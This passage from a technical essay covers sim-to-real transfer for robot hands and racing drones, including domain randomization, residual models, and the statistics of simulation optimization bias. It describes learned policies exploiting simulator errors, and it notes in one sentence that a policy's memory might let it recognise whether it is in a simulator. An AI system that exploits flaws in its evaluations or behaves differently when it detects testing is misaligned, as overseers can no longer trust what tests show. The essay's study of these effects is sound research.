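The policy was even more reliable in simulation, where it averaged 43.4 rotations per trial. If every rotation carried the same risk, that average implies a failure rate of about 0.6% per rotation, so the real hand failed about eight times as often. On the same assumption, the simulated median would have been about 120 without the limit of 50, so comparing the medians of 50 and 13 understates the gap. A dropped block wastes only a few seconds in a laboratory, and by that standard exploitation was contained.

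The shortfall also combines exploitation with ordinary error, since a screw hole can make any policy fail. It does show that the real hand was harder than a typical simulator in the training set. No simulator in OpenAI's randomized family had tendons or soft fingertips, so Muratore and colleagues' assumption that the real robot belongs to that family did not hold here.

By watching the robot, the team also found an improvement that barely showed in the simulated scores. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, so they trained a policy with that joint locked. The average in simulation went only from 43.4 rotations to 44.2, but the median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5, and the new policy's worst trial reached 9.

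The hand did worse with other objects. With an eight-sided prism, the median was 30 rotations in a row in simulation and 5 on the physical hand. With a sphere, the team never got more than a few in a row. They suggest that they may not have randomized the settings that govern rolling, or that rolling objects are more sensitive to unmodelled details such as the screw holes. If the first explanation is right, the sphere result shows that the method depends on engineers guessing what the simulator might get wrong.

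### Learning about the hand while using it

Randomization would normally force a compromise, because the best way to handle a light, slippery block isn't the best way to handle a heavy, rough one. Andrychowicz and colleagues partly avoided this by giving the policy a *recurrent* network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next that can serve as a memory. The policy can then adjust its movements based on how the block responded to earlier ones. The block's size was not among the policy's inputs, but after five seconds of simulated handling, the contents of its memory predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

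In the simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and well. Memory helped only when the physics varied, as one would expect if the policy used it to infer the current physics. On the real hand, policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) tested this explanation more directly. In 10,000 simulated trials, a later policy repeatedly flipped a Rubik's cube over. After the first few flips, it needed about 4 seconds per flip, 1.6 seconds less than for the first. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they changed the physics and left the memory intact, it also failed more often, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. After they disabled a joint, failures jumped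 and then gradually declined, though the policy never did as well as one that had started with the broken joint.

Some of the early slowness came from awkward starting positions, since erasing the policy's memory later in a trial caused a smaller delay than the start did. The recovery after each change is harder to explain without learning. All of these tests took place in simulation, so they show that the policy could adapt to the kinds of variation it had trained on, but not how well it adapted to a real hand with different kinds of errors. The same ability might also let a policy recognise whether it is in a simulator.

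### Widening the ranges automatically

The 2018 result depended on manual tuning as well as randomization. Akkaya and colleagues write that the tuning took months, during which the team repeatedly adjusted the randomization and checked the result on the robot, so it was using the real hand to find and correct failures. When they later reran the 2018 policy, after changes to both the hand and the simulator, its median on the hand fell from 13 to 2, while its median in simulation was still 50. ANYmal's policies had kept working through months of wear and repairs, but this policy had been fitted much more closely to one robot in its original condition.

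The team replaced hand-tuning with *automatic domain randomization*. Training starts in a single simulator, with values measured on the real hand. Each randomized quantity $\lambda_i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, which start out equal, and the computer draws its value uniformly between them. At intervals, the computer sets one quantity to one of its limits, draws the others as usual and tests the policy. If the average score is above a high threshold, it moves that limit outwards, and if the score is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back in. The simulators therefore become more varied only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them.

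Akkaya and colleagues expected this to favour general skill over memorized tricks. They reasoned that a network of limited size can memorize a special solution for a few simulators, but has to learn to adapt when the range is wide enough. They measured the width of the ranges by averaging the logarithm of $\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L$ over all quantities. The table below shows this measure converted to an average width relative to the narrowest set. The simulated scores all come from the hand-tuned ranges of 2018, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

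| Policy | Relative width of ranges | Simulated mean | Real mean | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, new training | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 1 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The hand-tuned policy and the large automatic one are the fairest pair to compare, because they trained for the same time with the same settings apart from the ranges. The hand-tuned policy scored slightly higher in simulation, where the test used the same ranges it had trained on, but it managed only a fifth as many rotations on the real hand. Choosing between them by simulated score would therefore have selected the policy that did worse on the real hand.

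The rest of the table is weaker evidence that wider ranges cause better transfer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Between XL and XXL, the ranges widened by about 9% while the mean on the real hand doubled. Longer training, other changes to the set-up or luck in ten trials could explain much of that jump. Akkaya and colleagues had also improved the simulator itself by adding some of the missing tendons and recalibrating the fingers, which they report helped significantly.

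The networks that locate the cube from camera images give a simpler demonstration. One such network, trained without randomization, misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones, where random guessing would average about 127. The version trained with randomization did slightly worse in simulation, at 6.5 degrees, but its error on real images was only 7.8 degrees.

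### What the hand did with the Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues then worked on a Rubik's cube, whose 26 pieces rub, lock and spring back in ways they could not simulate accurately. They built a plausible, roughly calibrated model and relied on automatic randomization to cover the remaining inaccuracies. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, while the team kept changing the simulator, the training method and the network.

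An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle. The policy only carried them out, one at a time, by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Most tests used a modified cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation.

In the measured trials, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard for the fingers as solving one and easier to set up. The full sequence required 26 face turns and 17 flips. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. When cameras also measured the face angles, it never completed the sequence and got halfway in two trials. The policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged fewer than two successful moves.

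A 20% success rate is low for a finished product, but each success took 43 moves in a row, which a policy that failed on half its moves would almost never complete. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves per trial with a cube that the policy's designers had barely calibrated. It also kept making some progress when they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or prodded the cube with a stuffed giraffe, although they did not measure how much these disturbances reduced its performance.

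### Later hands

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) repeated the block task with different equipment. Its four-fingered Allegro Hand cost about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. It used three ordinary cameras, a different physics engine and eight graphics processors, while OpenAI had needed 32 graphics processors and a cluster of 400 servers. The target could also be any orientation of the cube, whereas OpenAI had only used targets with a face pointing straight up.

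Handa and colleagues too widened the ranges automatically, moving a limit outwards when the policy averaged more than 20 successes there and inwards when it averaged fewer than 5. The multiplier on the cube's friction started at 0.3 to 0.9 and ended at 0.01 to 1.60. The maximum chance that a reading of the cube's position would arrive late rose from 5% to 47%. These numbers describe what the policy could tolerate in simulation and aren't estimates of the real hand. Because the method tests one limit at a time, it doesn't establish that the policy can handle several extremes at once. They ran the procedure separately on each processor partly to reduce this problem.

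*ViserDex* (Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists DeXtreme's average on the real cube as 27.8 consecutive successes. OpenAI's camera-based policy averaged 15.2 in 2018. Handa and colleagues caution that the two systems are not directly comparable because the hands differ, but their result makes it unlikely that the original success depended on a peculiarity of OpenAI's hand or simulator.

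Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged 35.4 on the cube with an Allegro Hand and a single camera. Their lead over DeXtreme was smaller than the spread between runs, and they ran each object only five times. The difference in training is more informative. They dropped most of the automatic randomization and instead made the task gradually harder, with longer delays, stricter penalties for jerky movement and less time per target. Then, like Lee and colleagues with ANYmal, they trained a second policy to copy the first from noisy observations. Training the first policy for the cube took 26 hours on one consumer graphics card. A policy can therefore transfer without very wide physical randomization, although this team still varied properties such as mass and added noise and delays.

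Their results with other objects show how much the remaining errors matter. The hand averaged 87.6 successes with a small globe, so this kind of training can work with round objects, even though OpenAI's hand had failed with a sphere. Bhardwaj and colleagues noticed that the hand moved more smoothly with slightly soft objects, such as the globe and a rubber duck. The simulator did not model that softness, which seems to have made reality easier than the simulation. With a tablet bottle, the hand averaged only 12.6 successes. The team blames the label's very low friction, which they had not modelled.

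Other groups have returned to measuring the real machine. *DexNDM* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the hand's motion that, like ANYmal's actuator network, treats each joint separately. It learns from real interactions, which the robot collects largely by itself. With this model, a single policy rotated animal figures, very small objects and objects more than five times as long as they were wide, with the wrist in various positions.

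According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation is still the standard method for turning objects in the hand, and policies trained this way can now twist lids off bottles that were not in their training. Many of the tasks remain narrow. The hand in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), for instance, turns a cube around one fixed axis in 90-degree steps, partly because it has fewer independent joints than a human hand.

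The usual methods do not guarantee successful transfer either. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports cube-turning trials on another robot hand, the LEAP Hand, after the researchers had measured the hardware and randomized the simulator. The better policy averaged 2.0 successes before dropping the cube. A policy trained on several kinds of hand averaged 1.1 and reached no targets in six of its ten trials.

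## Drone racing: correcting the simulator with a minute of real flight

Dropping the block did little more than end the trial for OpenAI's robot hand, but a racing drone that clips a gate can crash. The fastest route passes close to the gates, so training for speed pushes a policy to use all the room the simulator allows, including room that a real drone would not have.

Human drone racers wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera, and they steer through a course of gates at speeds that can reach 100 kilometres per hour or more. Two research teams have beaten champion pilots with policies trained in simulation. One, led from the University of Zurich, measured its simulator's errors on the race course and corrected them. The other, at Delft University of Technology, relied on domain randomization, which had performed poorly in the Zurich team's tests.

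### Swift and its two corrections

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races using only the sensors and computer it carries. Its perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation using a motion-tracking camera and a neural network that finds the gates in the image. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, takes this estimate and the position of the next gate and outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give. Training rewarded the policy for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and penalized it for crashing. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

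The simulator was already close to the real drone before the correction. The team had modelled the drop in battery voltage under load, reproduced the flight controller's motor commands to within 1%, and estimated the aerodynamic forces from real flights on the race track. The correction needed only about 50 seconds of flight, but it built on this earlier measurement.

To collect those 50 seconds, the researchers flew the simulator-trained policy for three full runs. Motion capture, a system of cameras around the hall that track the drone, gave the policy its exact position, while the drone recorded what its own sensors would have told it. The team then fitted two residual models, one for motion and one for perception. Let $s$ be the drone's true state and $c$ the commanded thrust. The corrected simulator computes the acceleration $a$, and the estimate $\hat{s}$ that the policy receives, as

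$$a = a_{\text{physics}}(s,c) + a_{\text{res}}(s,c), \qquad \hat{s} = s + \varepsilon(s)$$

The motion correction $a_{\text{res}}$ comes from the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones. The simulator draws the perception error $\varepsilon$ at random from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces many error curves consistent with the recordings. Kaufmann and colleagues used different models for the two errors because the motion errors were largely repeatable, while the perception errors varied from run to run. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator and then raced it using the drone's own sensors.

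Both models limit what an optimizer can gain by straying from the recorded data. The motion correction averages five recorded corrections and can't exceed the largest of them, so the policy won't find a state where it becomes enormous. A Gaussian process of this kind becomes less certain away from its data, so the simulated perception errors vary more there and make unfamiliar situations harder for the policy. The physics model underneath has no such safeguard. Far from the recordings, the motion correction uses the nearest recorded values, whether or not they apply.

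In the data-collection flights, before either correction, the policy completed three full runs in 50 seconds, which is roughly racing pace. Errors in the simulated motion did not stop it from getting round the course when it was given its exact position. The perception model therefore probably contributed more to the transfer than the motion correction did, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe their noise models as instrumental. In ANYmal's case, the learned motor model had been decisive.

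### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Swift raced three champions, who each had a week to practise on the course and flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race took 17.5 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time.

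This record is too short to show that Swift was the better racer, since an evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time. Swift also had a physical advantage, with a reaction time of 40 milliseconds against an average of 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. But containment requires only that the policy do its task, and here the opponents, rather than the researchers, set the standard for success.

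Four of the ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from flying more slowly than the pilot. Swift could not detect other drones, so its collisions with the opponent came from a missing part of the task. The gate collisions are the most likely sign of remaining exploitation. Passing closer to the frame saves time, but only if the simulator accurately models how precisely the drone can fly. But ordinary sensing errors could have caused the same crashes, and four collisions in at most 525 gate passages is a low rate.

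Swift's reward also left out winning, which is what a racer wants. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing, but Swift flew for the fastest expected time whatever its position in the race. A more accurate simulator would not have changed this, because the cause was the reward.

### A randomized policy that could not finish a lap

Swift's training did not randomize the drone's dynamics, which Kaufmann and colleagues present as a departure from earlier work, including OpenAI's robot hand. The simulated perception errors were random, but the team drew them from a measured distribution instead of choosing wide ranges.

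Swift's developers compared their method with a policy trained in one idealized simulator, a policy trained with randomized dynamics and observations, and a conventional controller following a route computed in advance. They tested all four in simulated settings that combined simple or realistic aerodynamics with perfect or noisy sensing. With simple aerodynamics and perfect sensing, every method finished, and the conventional controller was fastest. In each of the other three settings, Swift's method finished with small increases in lap time, and none of the others completed a lap.

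The comparison was run entirely in simulation, so it doesn't show how the randomized policy would have flown on the real drone. It also favoured Swift, because the errors in the noisy settings came from the same residual model that Swift had trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was not entirely fair, and they repeated the test with noisy sensing and simple aerodynamics after giving every method the same noise model. The other methods then got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

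The repeat did not give the other controllers Swift's data on the drone's motion. The randomized policy was trained on variations of the idealized dynamics, and the methods section describes the randomization in one sentence, without the ranges. Varying the settings of a model that lacks certain aerodynamic effects does not add those effects, just as varying friction did not add screw holes to OpenAI's simulated hand. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against randomizing a poor model than against randomizing a good one.

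### A second round of correction

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether one correction was enough. They flew the corrected policy using the drone's own sensors, fitted new residual models to those flights and trained the policy again. In simulation, the old and new policies differed by 0.02 seconds in lap time and by 0.09 ± 0.08 metres in distance from the gate centres. For comparison, the team reports a difference of 0.16 seconds between Swift's single-lap time and the human pilots'.

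The first corrected policy hardly changed when it was trained further with a new residual model based on its own real flights. This suggests that re-optimizing in the corrected simulator had not led the policy to large new errors, or at least to none that affected its route or pace, because a policy that relied on large errors should have changed a lot. For example, if it had found a turn where the simulator gave the drone too much lift, flying that turn in reality would have recorded the missing lift. The new residual model would then have removed the extra lift from the simulator, and further training would have had to change the turn.

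The evidence is limited because the comparison took place in simulation and included no real flights by the new policy. Training also resumed from the old policy, so the new one may have stayed close to the old route even if a quite different route would have scored higher by exploiting some other error. The average difference was 9 centimetres, but the difference at a single gate could have been larger. The comparison is still a more direct check than a successful flight, because it tests for the change in behaviour that repairing an exploited error would cause.

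### MonoRace: winning on somebody else's drone

Swift raced in a flight laboratory where the researchers controlled the conditions, the hardware and the track, as TU Delft points out in its account of its own later win. At the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's competition in April 2025, the organizers designed all three. Fourteen teams competed in the finals, according to Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi's $1 million prize pool*. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera, and the rules banned external tracking at every stage, so no team could measure its perception errors there the way Kaufmann and colleagues had.

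*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Delft system that won. Its policy has three layers of 64 units and runs on the drone's flight controller. It commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, replacing the conventional control loop that translated Swift's commands. A separate system estimates the drone's state from the camera and motion sensors. Team member Guido de Croon explains in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the policy trained in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator" with no simulated vision.

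The Delft team first estimated the simulator's parameters, such as drag and motor response, from recordings of high-speed flight. They then randomized these values by up to a set percentage, and the policy transferred to the real drone without further training on real flights. Bahnam and colleagues credit this extensive randomization with helping to close the gap between simulation and reality at speeds where aerodynamic effects are hard to predict.

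The simulated gates were also made much smaller than the real ones, with openings 0.40 to 0.55 metres wide instead of 1.5 metres. The simulator treated the drone as a point, so with a 0.40-metre opening, the policy had to pass within 0.2 metres of the centre both horizontally and vertically. The real drone is about 0.3 metres wide and would touch the frame only when about 0.6 metres off centre. This left a margin of about 0.4 metres for position errors caused by effects the simulator did not model. The incorrect gate size lowers a careless policy's score, so a policy cannot score higher by exploiting it.

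The team trained several policies during the competition and named each after its fastest real time in seconds. The table gives three of them.

| Policy | Randomization around measured values | Simulated gate opening | On the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 15–50% | 0.55 m (0.45 m at two gates) | Fastest run, 16.56 s |
| M17 | 33–50% | 0.45 m | 5 of 7 flights succeeded |
| M23 | 40–55% | 0.40 m | 38 of 43 flights succeeded |

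M17 won the main event, a time trial over two laps of 11 gates. In the knockout tournament against human champions, M17 flew the quarter-final and M16 flew the semi-final and final. The official results list no finishing time for the three human opponents in those heats, or for the Delft drone in the final, so the results of these heats depended at least as much on staying in the air as on speed.

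Bahnam and colleagues also flew each policy 100 times in simulators randomized by 30%. The real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, which suggests that selection had not inflated the simulated speeds by much. Crash rates matched less well. About 90% of simulated runs succeeded for every policy, but the simulator omitted the errors in vision-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes. Completion times come only from runs that finish, so they can look accurate even when the simulator badly underestimates how often runs fail.

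### Failures outside the randomized ranges

One early Delft policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, and the real motors overheated. The simulator did not model motor temperature, so training did not penalize overheating. Switching between extremes is often the fastest way to steer a machine, and training probably favoured it for that reason. If so, this was simulator exploitation, and varying the simulator's parameters over wider ranges would not have discouraged it because every version omitted heat. The team responded by penalizing large changes in the motor commands, much as Hwangbo and colleagues had penalized abrupt changes in ANYmal's torque.

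Fast flight also overloaded the accelerometer. Hard turns combined with vibration pushed it past its limit of 16 times gravity, its readings became erratic, and the drone lost track of its position. Both of M17's crashes happened this way. The researchers had the drone compare each reading with the acceleration predicted by the simulator's equations and use the prediction when the two differed too much. M17 crashed in two of four flights without this correction and completed all three with it. The equations were evidently accurate enough during these turns to replace the faulty readings, although seven flights are a small sample.

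Other failures had little to do with the simulator. Camera cables bent under acceleration and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted 8% to 75% of the images in ten recorded flights and contributed to two crashes. In a race among four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into a slower one because it could not detect it.

### Why randomization failed for one team and worked for the other

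The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kaufmann and colleagues randomized an idealized model and then tested the policy against aerodynamics that the model lacked. Bahnam and colleagues randomized a model they had fitted to fast flights and extended with additional drag and propeller effects. During M16's fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds mostly stayed within 30% of this model's predictions, and the drone remained stable when they did not.

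The teams also used randomization for different purposes. In two of the three settings where the Zurich team's randomized policy failed, it had to cope with drifting position estimates. The Delft team randomized only the drone's physical properties and worked extensively on the position estimates separately. The simulator predicted crashes poorly where it omitted perception errors, which is consistent with the Zurich team's view that those errors need a separate model.

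Motion capture on the race course lets a team measure its simulator's errors and fit a policy tightly to one drone. Teams without it can instead randomize the simulator's parameters over wide ranges, but this tends to make the policy slower. M16, the fastest Delft policy, had the narrowest ranges for several parameters. The slower policies had wider ranges, but some also had a cap on their reward for speed, so randomization alone may not explain the difference.

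Neither team reports a real-flight comparison of policies trained with and without randomization, which would settle the matter. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their randomized policy only in simulation, and Bahnam and colleagues report no real flights by a policy trained without randomization. Tests on OpenAI's robot hand did make that comparison on hardware, and randomization helped considerably, but the task and the simulator's errors were very different.

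### Racing without outside measurement

Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, tested a different system on a close copy of Swift's course, in a hangar without motion capture. A program computed the fastest route from a model of the drone, and a controller followed it by repeatedly planning a short distance ahead. The drone had no learned policy, but its route was still optimized against a flawed model, because the route planner ignored air drag.

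The team limited the effect of model errors by understating the drone's thrust in the planner. The real drone could produce thrust of about seven times its weight, but they set the planner's maximum at 3.8 times. When they raised that figure on an earlier course, a sharp hairpin became a point of failure. Like the undersized gates in the Delft simulator, the lower figure sacrifices some speed to leave room for model errors.

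In the hangar, the drone averaged 6.02 seconds per lap, against 5.80 for the world champion Minchan Kim. It crashed four times in 45 laps, three of them in collisions with Kim's drone. Its lap times varied much less than his. On the earlier course, which did have motion capture, the drone had been slightly faster than Kim on average even when it used only its own sensors. But the tracks differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of losing motion capture.

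Kim raced a drone from the same institute, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, at the league's second championship in January 2026. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) gives the TII team's fastest lap as 12.03 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.83. Kim still won the best-of-nine final, and *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes it as a wait for the autonomous drone to make a mistake. With the score tied at four wins each, the TII drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. TII's 2025 system had not used a learned policy, so this loss is weak evidence about training in simulation.

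### Known courses and steady light

Swift trained on the layout of the course it raced, used a map of the gates to find its position, and relied on aerodynamic and residual models built from flights there. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the errors they measured depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors, so a new course requires new data. MonoRace needed less measurement, but it also trained on the competition layout. Its position estimates rely on the gates' known coordinates, according to Bahnam and colleagues, although Live Science reports that it flew without a preloaded map.

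Changes in light can also cause failure, because Swift's perception system relies on the course looking as it did in the training images. Kaufmann and colleagues expect that training in more varied conditions would help, and Bosello and colleagues got their drone to fly in changing sunlight after retraining its vision on images of the hangar. The problem persists in top-level racing. In Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, an Arabic report on the 2026 final, TII researcher Aaesha AlShehhi says that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make hers lose control.

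She also says the main difference between Kim and her drone was that he could recover from a crash. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train Swift to recover from crashes, and its simulated episodes ended on collision. Its training therefore covered nothing that happens after a crash, so the real drone's success depends on staying within the conditions it trained for.

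The AI Grand Prix, a newer competition founded by the American defence company Anduril, removes some of this familiarity. Every team uses the same drone. Drone Champions League says teams first race their software in a virtual environment, and the best then adapt it to real flight. According to Lupa.cz's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, about 3,000 teams entered, and 15 reached a semi-final in California, where nobody knew the exact gate positions in advance. One team's drone flew into the frame of the first gate at full speed. A Czech team broke two of its four drones but finished ninth by flying slowly and finding each gate before approaching it. Ten teams qualified for the final in Ohio, which was still to come in mid-November 2026.

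This competition is close to an experiment on simulation optimization bias, because the organizers picked a few programs out of thousands based on their virtual results and then flew them on real drones. To estimate the bias, the organizers would need to publish each finalist's virtual and real times on comparable courses, and how much its team changed the software in between.

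## Which ingredients contained exploitation and what each assumes

One team beat champion drone pilots without randomizing the drone's physics and another randomized it heavily, so randomization cannot be the whole explanation for successful transfer. The walking-robot and robot-hand projects used other mixtures of ingredients. The table compares all these projects and marks the type of evidence for each ingredient. "Hardware test" means a team removed or replaced the ingredient and ran the resulting policy on the real machine. "Simulated test" means the team made that comparison only in simulation, and "explanation" means the case for the ingredient rests on the team's own reasoning.

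| Ingredient | ANYmal | OpenAI's hand | Racing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the real machine | Under 4 minutes of motor recordings (hardware test) | A few minutes of finger movements, used to calibrate the simulator (explanation) | Swift: 50 seconds of flight (simulated test). Delft: recordings of fast flight (explanation) |
| Randomized physics | Small changes to masses and joint positions (explanation) | Wide ranges for friction, masses, delays and more (hardware test) | Swift: none; a randomized rival failed in a simulated test. Delft: up to 55% around measured values (explanation) |
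| Restricted observations or actions | Bounded activation function, to limit extreme commands (hardware test) | No touch sensors (explanation); wrist joint locked in a later policy (hardware test) | Swift: only thrust and rotation commands (explanation). Delft: direct control of the motors |
| Penalties on implausible commands | Abrupt changes in torque (explanation) | None described | Swift: jerky flight (explanation). Delft: large changes in motor commands, added after motors overheated (explanation) |
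| Memory of recent motion | In the later rough-ground policy, credited jointly with other changes | Recurrent network (hardware test) | None described |
| Earlier trials on the machine | Joint-speed limits relaxed; simulated stairs rebuilt | Months of adjusting the ranges and checking on the hand | Swift: correction after three data flights. Delft: repairs for overheating and sensor overload |

The last row has no marks because no team reports what it would have achieved without trying things on the machine first.

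All five hardware tests come from ANYmal and the hand. They show that an ingredient mattered for transfer, but mostly not whether it prevented exploitation or just reduced ordinary model error. The results also depend on which other ingredients were used. Varying ANYmal's body was not enough to make a policy trained with ideal motors transfer, and calibrating the simulated hand was not enough without randomization.

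Muratore and colleagues tested randomization on much simpler machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, where each policy had 40 trials with the plate and ten with the cart, they failed in all but two of the plate trials and in every cart trial. Policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases. The team suspects that the single simulator had the wrong friction for the plate, which could have made a policy fail even if it hadn't exploited the simulator.

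### What each ingredient needs

In the notation used earlier, a policy's simulated score $S(\pi)$ is its real score $R(\pi)$ plus the simulator's error $E(\pi)$. Exploitation occurs when training selects a policy because its $E$ is large. Data from the real machine reduce $E$ itself if the recordings cover what the finished policy will do. This coverage is much easier to get for one motor than for a whole body. The machine must also stay roughly as it was when the engineers measured it. OpenAI's 2018 policy did far worse after the team changed the hand.

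Restrictions shrink the set of policies that training can reach. For example, a policy cannot exploit a badly simulated touch signal that it never receives. Having fewer candidates helps little by itself, because cutting a million equally good candidates to a thousand at random lowers the expected overestimate by only about a third. The restriction has to remove the candidates with unusually large errors, so engineers need to know roughly where those errors are. The task must also remain possible under the restriction.

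Penalties leave every policy available and make some of them score worse. Let $P(\pi)$ be the penalty on a policy, and suppose that training now picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $S - P$. If $P(\pi) \ge E(\pi)$ for every policy that training could find, the penalized score never exceeds the real one. Comparing $\hat\pi$ with the really best policy $\pi^*$ then gives

$$R(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; S(\hat\pi) - P(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; S(\pi^*) - P(\pi^*) \;=\; R(\pi^*) - \left[P(\pi^*) - E(\pi^*)\right]$$

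The term in square brackets limits the loss, so a penalty can be enormous for strange policies without doing any harm, as long as it is small for the best one. The condition that $P$ be at least $E$ everywhere is harder to meet. A penalty on abrupt torque covers only the errors that policies exploit through abrupt torque, and would not by itself stop ANYmal from using the sloping front of a simulated stair. Nobody in these cases tried to show that a penalty met the condition.

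Memory lets the policy change its behaviour while it is running on the real machine. This works only if the machine resembles something from training closely enough for the adjustment to be right, its peculiarities last long enough for the policy to detect them, and the first few mistakes are survivable.

Trials on the real machine catch failures that the other ingredients miss, but only if those failures are visible, tolerable and frequent enough to occur during testing. A machine with a true failure rate of about $3/n$ would still complete $n$ trials without a failure one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the failure is a dropped block, a rate of around 5% is tolerable, and a few dozen trials will reveal it.

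### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose that training uses $n$ simulators drawn at random, and split each simulator's error about a policy into two parts:

$$S_i(\pi) = R(\pi) + E_{\text{shared}}(\pi) + E_i(\pi)$$

The shared part of the error is the same in every simulator, like the screw holes that OpenAI left out of every simulated hand. The other part varies between simulators, like friction that is too high in one and too low in the next. The shared error still differs from one policy to another, which is why training can exploit it.

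Assume that the varying part averages zero and is independent from one simulator to the next. The average score over the $n$ simulators is then

$$\bar S_n(\pi) = R(\pi) + E_{\text{shared}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i(\pi)$$

If the shared errors have standard deviation $b$ across policies and the varying errors have standard deviation $v$, the total error has standard deviation $\sqrt{b^2 + v^2/n}$. For equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by

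$$m_N\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{v^2}{n}}$$

on average, where $m_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ standard normal draws, about 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.86 for a million. The next table sets $v = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which are invented values.

| Simulators | Overestimate, 1,000 candidates | Overestimate, 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.48 |
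| Unlimited | 1.62 | 2.43 |

Most of the reduction in the overestimate comes from the first ten simulators. Going from a hundred to an unlimited number barely reduces it further, whereas with a hundred simulators and a thousand candidates, halving the error the simulators share would cut it from 1.65 to 0.87. Searching more candidates also offsets the benefit of more randomization. A million candidates in unlimited simulators produce a larger overestimate than a thousand candidates in ten.

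This helps explain why measurement and randomization are poor substitutes for each other. Measuring the motors or the aerodynamics can reduce errors that every simulator shares, while randomization can reduce only errors that differ between simulators. OpenAI's hand had large errors of both kinds.

Averaging a policy's score over a family of simulated machines can also introduce a less obvious shared error. The average can differ from the policy's score on the particular robot in use, even if the family contains an exact copy of that robot. For example, a gait may do well on most simulated floors and badly on the floor in the laboratory. Drawing more simulators from the same family gives a more precise estimate of the average but does not bring that average closer to the gait's score on the real floor.

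### What the theorems require

Muratore and colleagues avoid this last problem by defining a policy's real score as its average over the family. They then prove that using more simulators cannot increase the simulation optimization bias. The average over $n+1$ simulators equals the average of the $n+1$ averages that each leave out one simulator. A single policy used for all of these groups cannot outscore policies chosen separately for each group. So the expected best score with $n+1$ simulators is no higher than with $n$, while the true optimum does not change.

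They used the idea to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one random set of simulators, then trains several reference policies on fresh sets, starting each from the candidate. It compares the candidate with each reference in that reference's simulators. If the references do much better, the candidate has probably fitted its own set too closely, so the algorithm starts again with more simulators. It stops when a statistical upper estimate of the difference drops below a chosen threshold.

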